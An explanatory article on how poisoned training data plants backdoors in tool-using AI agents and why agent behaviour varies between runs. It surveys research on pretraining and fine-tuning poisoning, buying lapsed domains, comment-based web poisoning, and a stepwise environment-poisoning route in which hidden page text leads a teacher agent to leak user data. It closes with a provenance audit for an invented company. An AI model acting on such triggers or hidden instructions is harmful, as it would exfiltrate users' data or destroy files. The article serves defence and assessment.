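# Poisoned Training Data and Unpredictable Behaviour in AI Agents

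## How training data shapes an agent, and why its actions vary

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or plants training data so that a model trained on it behaves in ways its developer never intended. Security researchers worried about such attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors long before large language models existed. Their concern grew with language models, which developers train on text from all over the public web, and has grown further with agents.

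An agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Depending on the tools, it may read files, run commands, send email or make payments. If a chatbot has learned something false, a person may catch the mistake before acting on it, but an agent with the same fault may run a command before anyone notices.

Agents are also inconsistent. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps and get different results, so a learned fault can appear in one run (one complete attempt at a task) and not in the next. Anyone deciding whether an agent is safe to use has to consider the fault and the inconsistency together, and knowing what causes each one helps.

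### From web text to an executed command

Suppose a user asks a small file-tidying agent to sort out a downloads folder. The agent has one tool, a terminal, which accepts typed commands to the operating system. Software around the model, usually called a scaffold, gives it the request and a description of the tool. The model only produces text. The scaffold finds a command in that text, runs it, and passes the terminal's output back to the model as more text. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. The record of what the agent observed and did is called its trajectory.

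A model learns that one command moves a file and another deletes it mostly during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It reads a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to give more probability to the token (a word or fragment of one) that actually comes next. Manuals, scripts and forum answers teach it what commands look like and when people use them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a command-line agent from scratch, so their method is a convenient guide. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. After pretraining, a model can continue a forum thread about messy folders, but it cannot yet be relied on to tidy a folder.

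Post-training covers the rest of the process, in which the model is trained on examples, preferences and rewards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model to reproduce worked examples. For the file agent, an example would hold a request followed by each command and the terminal's reply, until the task ends. The model learns from these examples how to write commands that the scaffold can recognise and what a sensible procedure looks like. Hu and colleagues mixed general instructions and reasoning problems with terminal tasks and some safety examples. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project on training models to use tools, fine-tuned on 30,395 demonstrations that a program had verified as successful. The training objective included only the assistant's own words, with the tools' replies kept as context, so the model practised what to type without having to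 predict what the terminal would print.

In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse response to the same situation, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Hu and colleagues used a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of replies that differed in safety. *Davinci-Tool* applied the method to tool decisions. It returned to a point partway through a task, tried alternative next steps, let each one play out, and kept the pairs in which one step led to a better verified outcome. The file agent might learn this way that looking inside a folder before emptying it tends to end better than emptying it first.

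In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, where a model imitates trajectories produced by another model or a person, and so never practises in the situations its own actions create. Good demonstrations rarely include recovery from mistakes that only the agent being trained would make. The weakness of reinforcement learning is that it teaches whatever the score rewards. For example, a file agent scored on how few files remained could learn to delete files.

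Developers sometimes mix the stages of training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such base model, whose developers included tool-use data in pretraining. After the same introductory fine-tuning, the model pretrained with this data trained more stably under reinforcement learning and reached a higher level than the one pretrained without it. Some of the early data was trajectories from the developers' own reinforcement-learning runs. A later model can therefore learn from an earlier agent's actions, including its mistakes.

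### Poisoned data, faulty data and backdoors

Suppose an old forum answer recommends a clean-up command that, on current systems, also removes hidden settings files. If the file agent learns to use the command from that answer, it has learned from faulty data, meaning training data that is wrong, outdated or unsuitable without anyone having intended harm. Poisoned data is training data that someone has altered or planted to change what a model learns. The training procedure treats both the same way because it processes only the text. But someone who poisons data can study the developer's filters and write text that passes them.

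An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, so that it misfiles invoices, misreads dates and fails more often at other tasks. Ordinary tests tend to catch this damage because it is so widespread. Another attacker may want the model to take a specific action under specific conditions. Good performance the rest of the time helps this attacker, because a developer who sees normal test scores has little reason to look further.

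Attackers usually make an agent take a chosen action through a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, date, file path or situation, and the harmful action it produces is called the payload. Hu and colleagues use the term "agentic backdoor" only when the payload is an action such as a terminal command or a tool call. Their backdoor made the agent run a program that the attacker could rewrite at any time after the model's release. They distinguish two types of trigger. One is a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other is ordinary text that occurs naturally on the target's machine, so the victim's own request supplies it.

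Two rates describe how a backdoor behaves. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered cases in which it appears. Researchers count attack success in more than one way, so that rate needs a label saying how it was counted. For their main figure, Hu and colleagues count a task as a success for the attacker if the payload appears in at least one of 32 runs. That figure can never be lower than the rate per run and may be far higher.

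Their experiment also shows how the training stages combine. The attacker controlled at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later stages, which all used clean data. Right after pretraining, the payload seldom appeared because the model had not yet learned the format the deployed agent uses. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor emerged. In the file agent's case, a planted document would supply a bad rule about certain folders, and clean training examples of issuing commands would later give the model a way to act on it. A developer who inspected only the fine-tuning examples would have found nothing wrong.

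### Temperature and sampling

A backdoor may not produce its payload every time its trigger appears, mainly because of how a language model turns its calculations into words.

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

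Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a given temperature, the relative likelihood of two candidates depends only on the gap between their scores. Candidate i is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T) times as likely as candidate j, so halving the temperature squares that ratio.

Suppose the file agent is about to issue its first command and has three candidates: list the folder's contents, move some files, or delete some files. A real command takes several tokens, but treating each as a single choice does no harm here. With invented scores of 3, 2 and 0, the formula gives:

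| Command | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the folder | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| Move files | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| Delete files | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5. Dividing each by the sum gives the third column. At 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential, and the agent's chance of opening with a deletion falls from about 1 in 28 to about 1 in 459. Raising the temperature increases that chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, gives a similar example in which a customer-service agent can deny a request outright. The probability of a denial is 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software treats the setting as a special case and usually takes the top-scoring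 token, a method called greedy decoding.

Whether a low temperature makes a backdoored agent safer depends on the scores. Lowering the temperature makes the poisoned action more likely if that action has the highest score, and can make it less likely otherwise. Suppose poisoned data teaches the file agent to delete when a certain kind of folder name appears, and this trigger raises the score for deletion from 0 to 2.5. The agent then deletes about 31% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 24% at 0.5. At zero it never deletes, because listing still has the highest score, 3, so anyone testing it at that setting would see a harmless agent. If the trigger instead raises the score for deletion to 4, the agent deletes about 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5, and every time at zero.

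Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse at its job. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. Devstral-2 did equally well either way.

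A computer chooses among the candidates according to their probabilities, using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two copies of a model with the same input, settings and seed will therefore write the same text, provided that the arithmetic comes out the same on both.

### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

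That condition often doesn't hold. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

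The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changes in order to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, the batch size changes with demand, and the low-level routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The file agent's next command can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the service. A popular explanation held that the order varies because a graphics chip adds numbers as its cores finish, but the lab found this incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly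 the same bits.

The company removed this source of variation by replacing the routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a small test, the new versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, a widely used serving program, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines. Customers of a hosted model cannot assume that the provider has switched them on. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of completions from OpenAI's commercial service in which the outputs diverged at a small number of token positions even with fixed seeds.

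Few splits are to be expected, because a rounding error is tiny and, at temperature zero, matters only where two candidates almost tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes, found negligible variation for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. It also found that this variation can change the text at temperatures above zero, where most people would attribute any difference to sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured several times more instability with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, than with FP16, which keeps more significant digits. A payload that is much more probable than any alternative should therefore appear regardless of server load, but one that nearly ties with a harmless command could appear under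 some loads and not others.

### Small differences in wording and tool results

So far the agent has received exactly the same input each time, but in practice it rarely does. One person asks it to "tidy" a folder and another asks it to "clean up" the folder, and in much ordinary writing "clean up" is more closely associated with deletion.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) measured how much such differences matter. It used 1,530 questions from three benchmarks in mathematics and question answering, and about 11,150 variants that kept the correct answer. Some variants paraphrased the question or swapped in synonyms. Others changed its order or layout, or added an irrelevant sentence. Across ten models, rewording changed an agent's answer more often than rearrangement did, by 19.7 percentage points on average, with the size of the edit held equal. Outside the Qwen family of models, the gap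 was 11.1 points. A small model wrote the rewordings and another small model checked them, so some may have changed the question's meaning, which would inflate the gap. The tasks were also very different from file management. Still, rewording had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold.

The step-by-step comparison is more useful to someone supervising an agent. After a rewording, the first action usually stayed the same but the reasoning drifted from the second step onwards, so a supervisor who checked only the first action would usually have missed the change.

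Tool results also differ between runs. Hydari and Iqbal write the observation an agent receives as a function of its action and the state of its surroundings at that moment. For example, a command that lists files returns different text once a download has finished. Web pages change, databases update, and a slow connection can cause a timeout that makes the scaffold retry. Setting a random seed controls none of this, so a run can be repeated exactly only if someone has frozen or recorded everything the tools return.

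### How one early difference redirects a long run

A difference in a chatbot's first sentence may only affect the phrasing, but once two runs of an agent differ, they tend to diverge further. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. When the agent runs a command, the result is added to the text the model uses to write the next command.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same tasks, using 60,000 trajectories from three open models in two scaffolds. The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero (greedy decoding). That delay of about fifty tokens is small in trajectories that commonly run to many thousands. Temperature zero did not make overall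 scores more stable either. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the standard deviation between repeated benchmark scores was 0.7 percentage points with sampling and 1.2 at temperature zero.

One pair of runs shows the mechanism. Qwen3-32B, running at temperature zero, had to repair a piece of Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with a phrase about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other with a phrase about checking the source. Both phrases seemed reasonable. The first run searched a single file at a location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

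Runs of the same task diverge much earlier with some models than with others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models and found that runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model, but in only 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The first search query largely determined the path. Longer paths were associated with more variation in all four models, but the cause is unclear, since a hard task could produce both.

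An early split between runs can also determine whether the agent encounters a backdoor's trigger. Suppose the trigger is the name of a subfolder. In one run the file agent lists only the top level of the downloads folder, sorts what it finds and stops. In another it lists everything and reads the subfolder's name. The model and the backdoor are identical in both runs, but in the first the scores never favour deletion, because a harmless early choice kept the agent from reading the trigger. The chance of harm on a real task therefore depends on both the chance that the agent encounters the trigger and the chance that it then acts on it. A test that always puts the trigger in the prompt measures only the second.

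### Two meanings of "indeterminate"

People call an agent's behaviour indeterminate either because the task and the model do not fix it in advance, so repeated runs can differ, or because nobody knows what the model has learned. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Only the first is indeterminate behaviour in the strict sense. A backdoor that fires whenever its trigger appears behaves consistently, and it surprises its victims only because they did not know about it.

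The distinction is blurry. A pseudo-random draw is determined by its seed, and the rounding on a busy server by the batch size, so an observer who knew both could predict even the "random" part. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a draw from a distribution before the seed is fixed and as an ordinary function of its inputs afterwards. The distinction still matters in practice to someone assessing an agent, because repetition helps with one kind of uncertainty and may not help with the other.

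If a tester who knows the trigger runs the file agent 20 times with the trigger present and sees six deletions, the observed attack success rate is 30%. The underlying probability could easily be 20% or 45%, and more runs under the same conditions would narrow the range. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) insist on separating the observed rate from the underlying probability it estimates. They compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among enrolled patients is evidence of the rate among patients in general, but the two can differ. They add that the estimate is meaningful only for the attacks and conditions that the test represents.

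A tester who did not know the trigger could not have found the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models by running clean tests, which leave the trigger out. The poisoned and unpoisoned models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on general benchmarks after pretraining. On a clean test of command-line skill after all the training, the models with the stronger form of poison got the opening token of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. The payload rate on that test was 0.0%. Repeating the test would measure the clean behaviour more precisely without revealing the backdoor. To find it, the tester would need other evidence, such as a record of the training text or a good guess at the trigger.

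## Finding where bad data can enter

Repeated clean tests may never reveal a backdoor, so anyone assessing an agent also needs to trace its training data, which usually comes from several sources. A company might take a base model from one firm, fine-tune it on a public collection of tool-use examples, add customer conversations from a vendor, and finish with recordings of another agent at work. Different people could have changed each of these at different times.

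### Tracing an agent back to its sources

It is easiest to start from the agent in use and work backwards.

1. Write down the exact version of the agent and every training stage that produced it, starting with the latest.
2. For each stage, list everything that went in: the starting model, the text or examples, the ratings, and the program or model that gave the scores.
3. If a model produced any of those inputs, trace that model too, along with the websites and tools it was using at the time.
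4. For each input, name everyone who could have changed it between its creation and the day training began. Include people who could change it for only a few minutes.
5. Record any evidence that the developer trained on the same copy that somebody checked.
6. Write down what nobody knows.

The usual evidence for step 5 is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two copies with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, though this does not show that the original was clean.

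Some branches will end in sources that nobody outside the developer can trace further, such as the web pages used to train a commercial model. These sources belong on the list, marked as unknown, because leaving them out would make the agent look better documented than it is.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on fine-tuning by what the attacker can reach. An attacker may be able to add training examples, edit the model's parameters directly, or upload data to a company's online fine-tuning service. An attacker may also publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of parameter changes that other developers download and combine with their own model. Adapters are easy to forget because people tend to think of them as add-ons, but each one is trained on its own data.

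Text that the agent only reads while working should go on a separate list. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating ability on a personal website. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers do not retrain and release large models overnight, so the chatbots probably found the page through live search. If so, the false answers should stop soon after the page comes down, whereas a model that had learned the ranking in training would keep repeating it.

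### Web text for pretraining

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could gain that ability.

Bad data can enter through lapsed domain names. Many large image collections contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures later. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compilers and its users see different things at the same address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each, for $60. To find out whether anyone still downloaded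 such collections, the researchers bought six domains from each of ten collections, served only error messages, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia was open to a different attack. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. Wikipedia copied articles in a fixed order on published dates, so an attacker could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. Without editing anything, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates were between 0.95% and 25.3%. The researchers expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attack well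 below these figures.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose. In one image collection, they found a domain whose new owner served advertisements in place of the pictures. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of domains from another collection.

Their remedy for lapsed domains was to publish a hash of every picture alongside its address, and the maintainers of six collections now do so. But a picture's hash also changes when a site harmlessly resizes or re-encodes it. As a result, of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a developer who discards every mismatch will throw away a lot of good data.

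Language models learn mainly from text, and Wikipedia is a small part of that. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, while about 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a way into those ordinary pages that requires no control over the site, which is to post a comment. They split the comment's journey into three stages and multiplied the probabilities, each conditional on the stage before:

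P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The 3.4% is the share of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release that had a recognisable comment section. The researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and extracted the plain text with the program Dolma 3's developers use. The planted text remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages still left, so 5.5% passed all three.

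At that rate, about 13 in every 10,000 attempts would reach the finished collection. Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as a working target, based on earlier research on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Reaching it would take roughly 190,000 attempts, but nearly all of them would fail at once on pages with no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments.

The researchers never posted anything on a live site, and a real attack could be harder. A comment section visible in a saved page may require an account, block automated posts or have closed years ago. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it leaves out the chance that no crawler returns after the comment is posted. It also uses one developer's filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

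The filters barely distinguished planted comments from original ones. They assess each page as a whole, so a comment can pass because of the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed crude poison such as repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims that read like ordinary opinion. The same kind of analysis ruled out web advertisements as a route, because the pages Common Crawl saves do not include their text.

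For an attack to work, planted text also has to change the model. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards removed most of the difference. The experiment tested only opinions, so it does not show that comments could make a model take an action, such as the terminal command in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

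### Poison Fountain

Carlini, Graf and their colleagues kept their poison off the live web, but other people have put theirs online. Poison Fountain is an online service that generates faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Website owners who oppose the companies' work can forward crawlers to it, so the crawlers collect its output instead of the site's own pages. Its purpose is to make models worse in general, and it does not appear to be designed to plant any particular backdoor.

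The earliest press report appears to be The Register's *AI industry insiders launch site to poison the data that feeds them*, from January 2026. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people are involved, some of whom work for major AI companies. Futurism attributes the claim about their employers to The Register's source. The reports place the launch in January, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to December 2025.

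Zhang and colleagues also provide the best evidence of how far the service's output has spread. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. Of the sample, 68.0% contained a false statement, broken logic, or a software function that was misused or did not exist. The researchers then ran the code through the filters published by StarCoder2, an open project for training models on code. These filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it works. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

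Three sets of web page filters passed 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text. Even the strict filters did not detect the errors. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

So far, little of this material has turned up in a public archive. Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the service's own address in Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026, ten of them code and four text. FineWeb, the training collection they searched, could not contain any because it ends in June 2025, before the service existed. They did find one page there from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers keep, so they may hold more. The high pass rate for code applies only if somebody uploads the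 code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers take their data from repositories, not web pages.

No one has measured Poison Fountain's effect on any model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on its output, and the press reports describe the project's aims. Poison Fountain is evidence that people are trying to poison web text and that some of their output has reached an archive developers use, but not that any agent now behaves differently.

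### Bought and public fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so the same number of bad examples makes up a larger share of the data. The people who can alter a public set include its uploader and anyone with editing rights. For a bought set, they include the vendor's staff, contractors and possibly suppliers.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three kinds of attacker against tool-using agents. One supplies poisoned training examples directly. Another controls a website or tool that misleads the agent recording the examples. The third publishes a base model that already contains a backdoor. All three want the trained agent to send private information to an outside server when it meets a trigger.

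The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests by calling tools, while another model plays the customer. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that an agent completes by browsing websites. The researchers trained mostly small open models. They used Qwen-2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters for τ-Bench, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion or Llama-3.1 with 8 billion for WebArena-Lite. They ran each τ-Bench experiment three times and each WebArena-Lite experiment twice. Their attack success rate, or leak rate, is the share of tasks in which the agent sends data to the attacker's address. The reported margins of error are consistent with counting each run separately, so these figures are not directly comparable to Hu and colleagues' "at least once in 32 runs" measure.

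For direct poisoning on τ-Bench, a larger Qwen model first recorded about 4,000 successful conversations from the benchmark's retail section. The researchers added poisoned trajectories in which the trigger appeared in the data the agent was reading, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server, and the conversation then carried on to a normal finish. On the 115 retail test tasks, 40 poisoned trajectories produced no leaks and 80 produced a leak rate of 1.02%. With 100, the rate was 97.13%. At 200, or 5% of the set, the researchers compared models of different sizes:

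| Model | Leak rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The WebArena training data consists of about 45,000 steps, each pairing what the agent saw with what it did next, so its counts can't be compared with counts of whole conversations. Poisoning 454 steps gave a leak rate of 99.1%, and the smallest number that produced any leaks was 225. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked in 98.2% of cases, while a random-looking trigger of the same length worked in 8.4%.

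A customer testing these agents would have found little wrong with their performance. Fine-tuning on the poisoned set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's completion rate on the retail tasks from 22.6% to 35.4%. Boisvert and colleagues report that poisoned models did about as well as models trained on clean data. Four off-the-shelf screening models missed more than 90% of the poisoned examples.

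The attack depended on the agent having a way to send data out, and for WebArena the researchers added one to the agent's usual actions. They argue that an agent without one could learn a different harmful action, such as deleting data or changing permissions, but they did not test this.

### Preference and reward data

For preference data, the list must also include whoever decides which of two responses is better. That may be a contract worker, a customer clicking a thumbs-up button, or a model following written criteria. Someone who cannot add training examples may still be able to vote for a bad response. For example, a group of customers could consistently favour responses in which a support agent gives refunds without checking the order.

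Filters built for web text are little help in finding poisoned preference data. Zhang and colleagues ran a published preference-data backdoor through the same web-text filters as Poison Fountain's output, using 2,000 pairs of poisoned and clean documents. The pass rates for poisoned and clean documents differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and some filters passed more of the poisoned ones. If an attacker only swaps the labels on two ordinary responses, there is no suspicious text to find. A record of who gave each rating and when would be better evidence, since it would at least show whether a few accounts supplied most of the unusual ratings.

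For reinforcement learning, the list should include whatever gives the scores, and who wrote and changed any scoring program. A scoring model needs a separate branch because it has its own training data. The list should also include programs that select examples. *Davinci-Tool* kept only demonstrations that a program had verified, so anyone able to edit that program could have influenced what the model learned.

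Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. They did not test reinforcement learning based on final results, but they expect it would leave their backdoor in place or even strengthen it, because an agent that leaks a customer's details and then completes the order still earns the reward.

### Recorded trajectories and environment poisoning

Developers often have a strong agent, the teacher, record examples for a cheaper one, the student. A developer who does this may own every file in the training set and still not control what is in it, because the teacher may visit websites and use tools that belong to other people. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack through those sites and tools environment poisoning. On the web, it works like this:

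1. The attacker adds text to a page that the teacher may visit. People looking at the page do not see the text, but the teacher does, because it reads the page's underlying structure. The text includes an instruction to send information to the attacker.
2. The teacher reads the page while practising some unrelated task, and follows the instruction.
3. The recording software saves what the teacher saw together with what it did.
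4. The developer's quality checks keep the recording because the task as a whole looks sensible.
5. The developer fine-tunes the student on the recordings, and the student learns to respond to that text with that action.
6. After release, the student meets the text again and sends out its user's information.

The attacker never accesses the training set. The original page doesn't need to stay online either, because the student has already learned from the recording.

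In the web version of the experiment, copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored websites with no fixed goal. Every four steps, another copy wrote a goal to match what the explorer had just done, and a further copy scored the result to filter out poor recordings. After this filtering, the final set of about 54,000 steps still included 1,242 poisoned ones (2.3%). On τ-Bench, the hidden instruction came from a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, and 200 of the 4,000 samples were poisoned.

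After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student leaked data in 100% of cases on τ-Bench, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student did so in 91.65% on WebArena. Task success also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

The attack in the final test resembles ordinary prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working contains instructions that mislead it. The researchers used the injected instruction itself as the trigger, and even before fine-tuning the students obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning made them far more likely to obey, but some of that rise may have come from the general training, which also made the students much better at using tools. Boisvert and colleagues compare the poisoned students with students that had no fine-tuning. A comparison with students trained on clean recordings would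 show how much the poison itself contributed.

The people who could have altered recorded trajectories include the owners of every website and tool the teacher used, and anyone who could post on those sites. A useful recording keeps the full page as the agent read it, including the parts people cannot see, because a screenshot could miss the only evidence of tampering.

### Base models that arrive already poisoned

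A developer who builds on someone else's model also relies on the data used to train it, usually without being able to see that data. The people who could have altered the model include its maker's staff, whoever controls the account that published it, and anyone who converted it to another format and re-uploaded it. A hash can show that a download matches the maker's release. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the customer may have only a version name to identify it.

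Fine-tuning on clean data did not make a poisoned model safe in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment. They took models fine-tuned on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena, then trained them further on clean examples. On τ-Bench they used up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them airline-service conversations and the rest general tool use, and tested the models on 25 airline tasks. The leak rate stayed above 90%. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean examples came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned. The starting models had been trained on far more poisoned data than the direct attack needed, so a lightly poisoned model might lose its backdoor more easily.

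### A worked example

Fernhill, an invented company, sells garden tools online. Its support agent looks up orders, issues refunds and emails customers. Fernhill downloaded an open base model, fine-tuned it on public and bought examples, and trained it further on customer ratings and on recordings made by a teacher agent. It also added an adapter from a model-sharing site to serve French customers.

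Fernhill could easily remove some of the doubts in the table. It could train its own adapter on French conversations from its records and record the teacher's early sessions again with full page contents. It has no practical way to trace the web text behind the base model, so it will have to rely on testing and on limits to what the agent can do.

| Source | Who can alter it | Evidence of origin | Remaining doubt |
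|---|---|---|---|
| Web text behind the base model | Anyone who can comment on a page, edit a wiki or buy a lapsed domain | The maker names Common Crawl and gives a cut-off date | Fernhill has no list of pages and cannot search the text |
| Base model file | The maker's staff; whoever controls the publishing account | The hash matches the one on the maker's site | The file is the one the maker released, but it may already contain a backdoor |
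| Public set of 20,000 tool-use examples | The uploader and four volunteer editors | Fernhill saved a copy and its hash on the day of download | Nobody knows who wrote about a third of the examples |
| 6,000 support conversations from a vendor | The vendor's staff and contractors | A contract, a delivery record and a worker number for each conversation | The vendor used a model to write some of them and will not name it |
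| Customer ratings of the agent's replies | Any customer, including one with several accounts | An account number and time for each rating | Fernhill has not checked for groups of linked accounts |
| Program that scores practice refunds | Three engineers at Fernhill | A full history of changes, with a second engineer's approval | The program checks that the refund went through, but not what else the agent did |
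| 3,000 trajectories from the teacher agent | Owners of the supplier sites it visited; people who post reviews there; makers of its tools | Full page contents and tool replies for the last 1,800 trajectories | The first 1,200 have only screenshots, so hidden text would not show |
| French-language adapter | An anonymous user of a model-sharing site | A username and an upload date | Fernhill knows nothing about the training data |

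## Judging how little poison is enough and whether later training removes it

Fernhill does not know who wrote roughly a third of its 20,000 public examples, and it has no list of the web pages used to train its base model. How much those gaps matter depends on how much poison an attacker needs to plant and whether later clean training would remove a backdoor. Researchers have measured both. The amounts that worked range from a few dozen fine-tuning examples to about half a million web documents, partly because they tested different payloads and measured success at different stages.

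### The fixed-share assumption

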